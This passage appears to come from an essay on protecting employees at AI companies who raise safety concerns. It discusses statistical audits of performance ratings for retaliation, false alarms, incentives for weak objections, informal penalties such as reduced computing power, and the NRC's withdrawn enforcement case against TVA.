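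Strategic complaints can also distort the audit. Suppose 40 people raise sincere concerns and four of them get low ratings, which matches the expected rate of 10%. Five weak performers file concerns because they can see a low rating coming, and all five get one. The auditor would find nine low ratings among 45 people, against an expected 4.5. Chance alone would produce nine or more only about 3% of the time, so the audit would raise an alarm even though no manager had retaliated.

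The auditor could correct for this by excluding employees whose managers had described the problem in writing before the concern was raised. That requires dated notes from throughout the year, which Google's managers reportedly often failed to keep. Excluding these employees also gives a hostile manager a reason to write criticism early, so the auditor should check whether the employee had already been objecting informally when the criticism was written.

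### Empty objections and honest feedback

Rewarding objections will produce more of them, including bad ones. A bonus for raising many concerns could lead employees to invent some, much as a bonus for a low injury count may encourage workers to hide injuries. Grading each objection on quality makes padding less worthwhile, because ten weak warnings would earn ten poor grades. Employees could still learn to write what the graders like, so the company could ask the graders to reread a sample a year later and check whether the well-written objections were also the useful ones.

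Managers also need to be able to criticise an employee who has raised a concern. They could criticise anything that would deserve the same criticism if the employee had never objected, such as late code or careless analysis.

Behaviour during the argument is harder to judge. If the engineer insulted a colleague in the launch meeting, the manager should be able to put that in the review. The second reader could ask whether the manager would have written the same about someone who insulted a colleague while arguing *for* the launch, though the answer will sometimes be a guess. Dislike of the objection can most easily affect the rating through vague complaints about tone, so the second reader should expect examples and dates.

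Some managers will still avoid criticising objectors because they don't want to explain themselves to a reader. The auditor could look for this by checking whether people who raised concerns get unusually few low ratings. With 40 such people, though, even no low ratings at all would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time, and one or none about 8% of the time, so only a very large effect would show in a single year.

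### Penalties outside the rating

People at AI companies may worry more about informal penalties than formal ones. One person who answered AIWI's anonymous survey expected the official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OSHA warns employers about isolating, ostracising or mocking people who report problems, or falsely accusing them of poor performance. A manager could do most of these things without changing the person's performance rating.

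The law may not help in such cases. In August 2020 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed fining the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) $606,942 after concluding that it had retaliated against two former employees for raising concerns about a chilled work environment, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes six-figure fine to TVA; cites two former execs*. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021) dismissed three of the four alleged violations because they did not legally involve an adverse action. The board also ruled that placing one of the employees on paid leave was not an adverse action, but it let the claim about her dismissal continue. NRC staff then withdrew the whole case, including the fine (Pillsbury, *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA*, 2021), so the board never decided whether the dismissal was retaliation.

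A company can set a wider definition for its own audit. Besides ratings, the auditor could compare promotions, transfers, training, departures and, at an AI lab, how much computing power people get for their research. A researcher who loses half their computing power may have a poor year and then receive a low rating that looks deserved. But each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent measures, each with a 4% false-alarm rate, a fair company would trigger at least one alarm about a third of the time, so the auditor should choose the most important measures in advance.

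Other penalties, such as colleagues no longer asking for the engineer's opinion, leave no record that an auditor could count. A confidential survey could detect some of these penalties, particularly if it went to everyone and asked what they had seen happen to other people.
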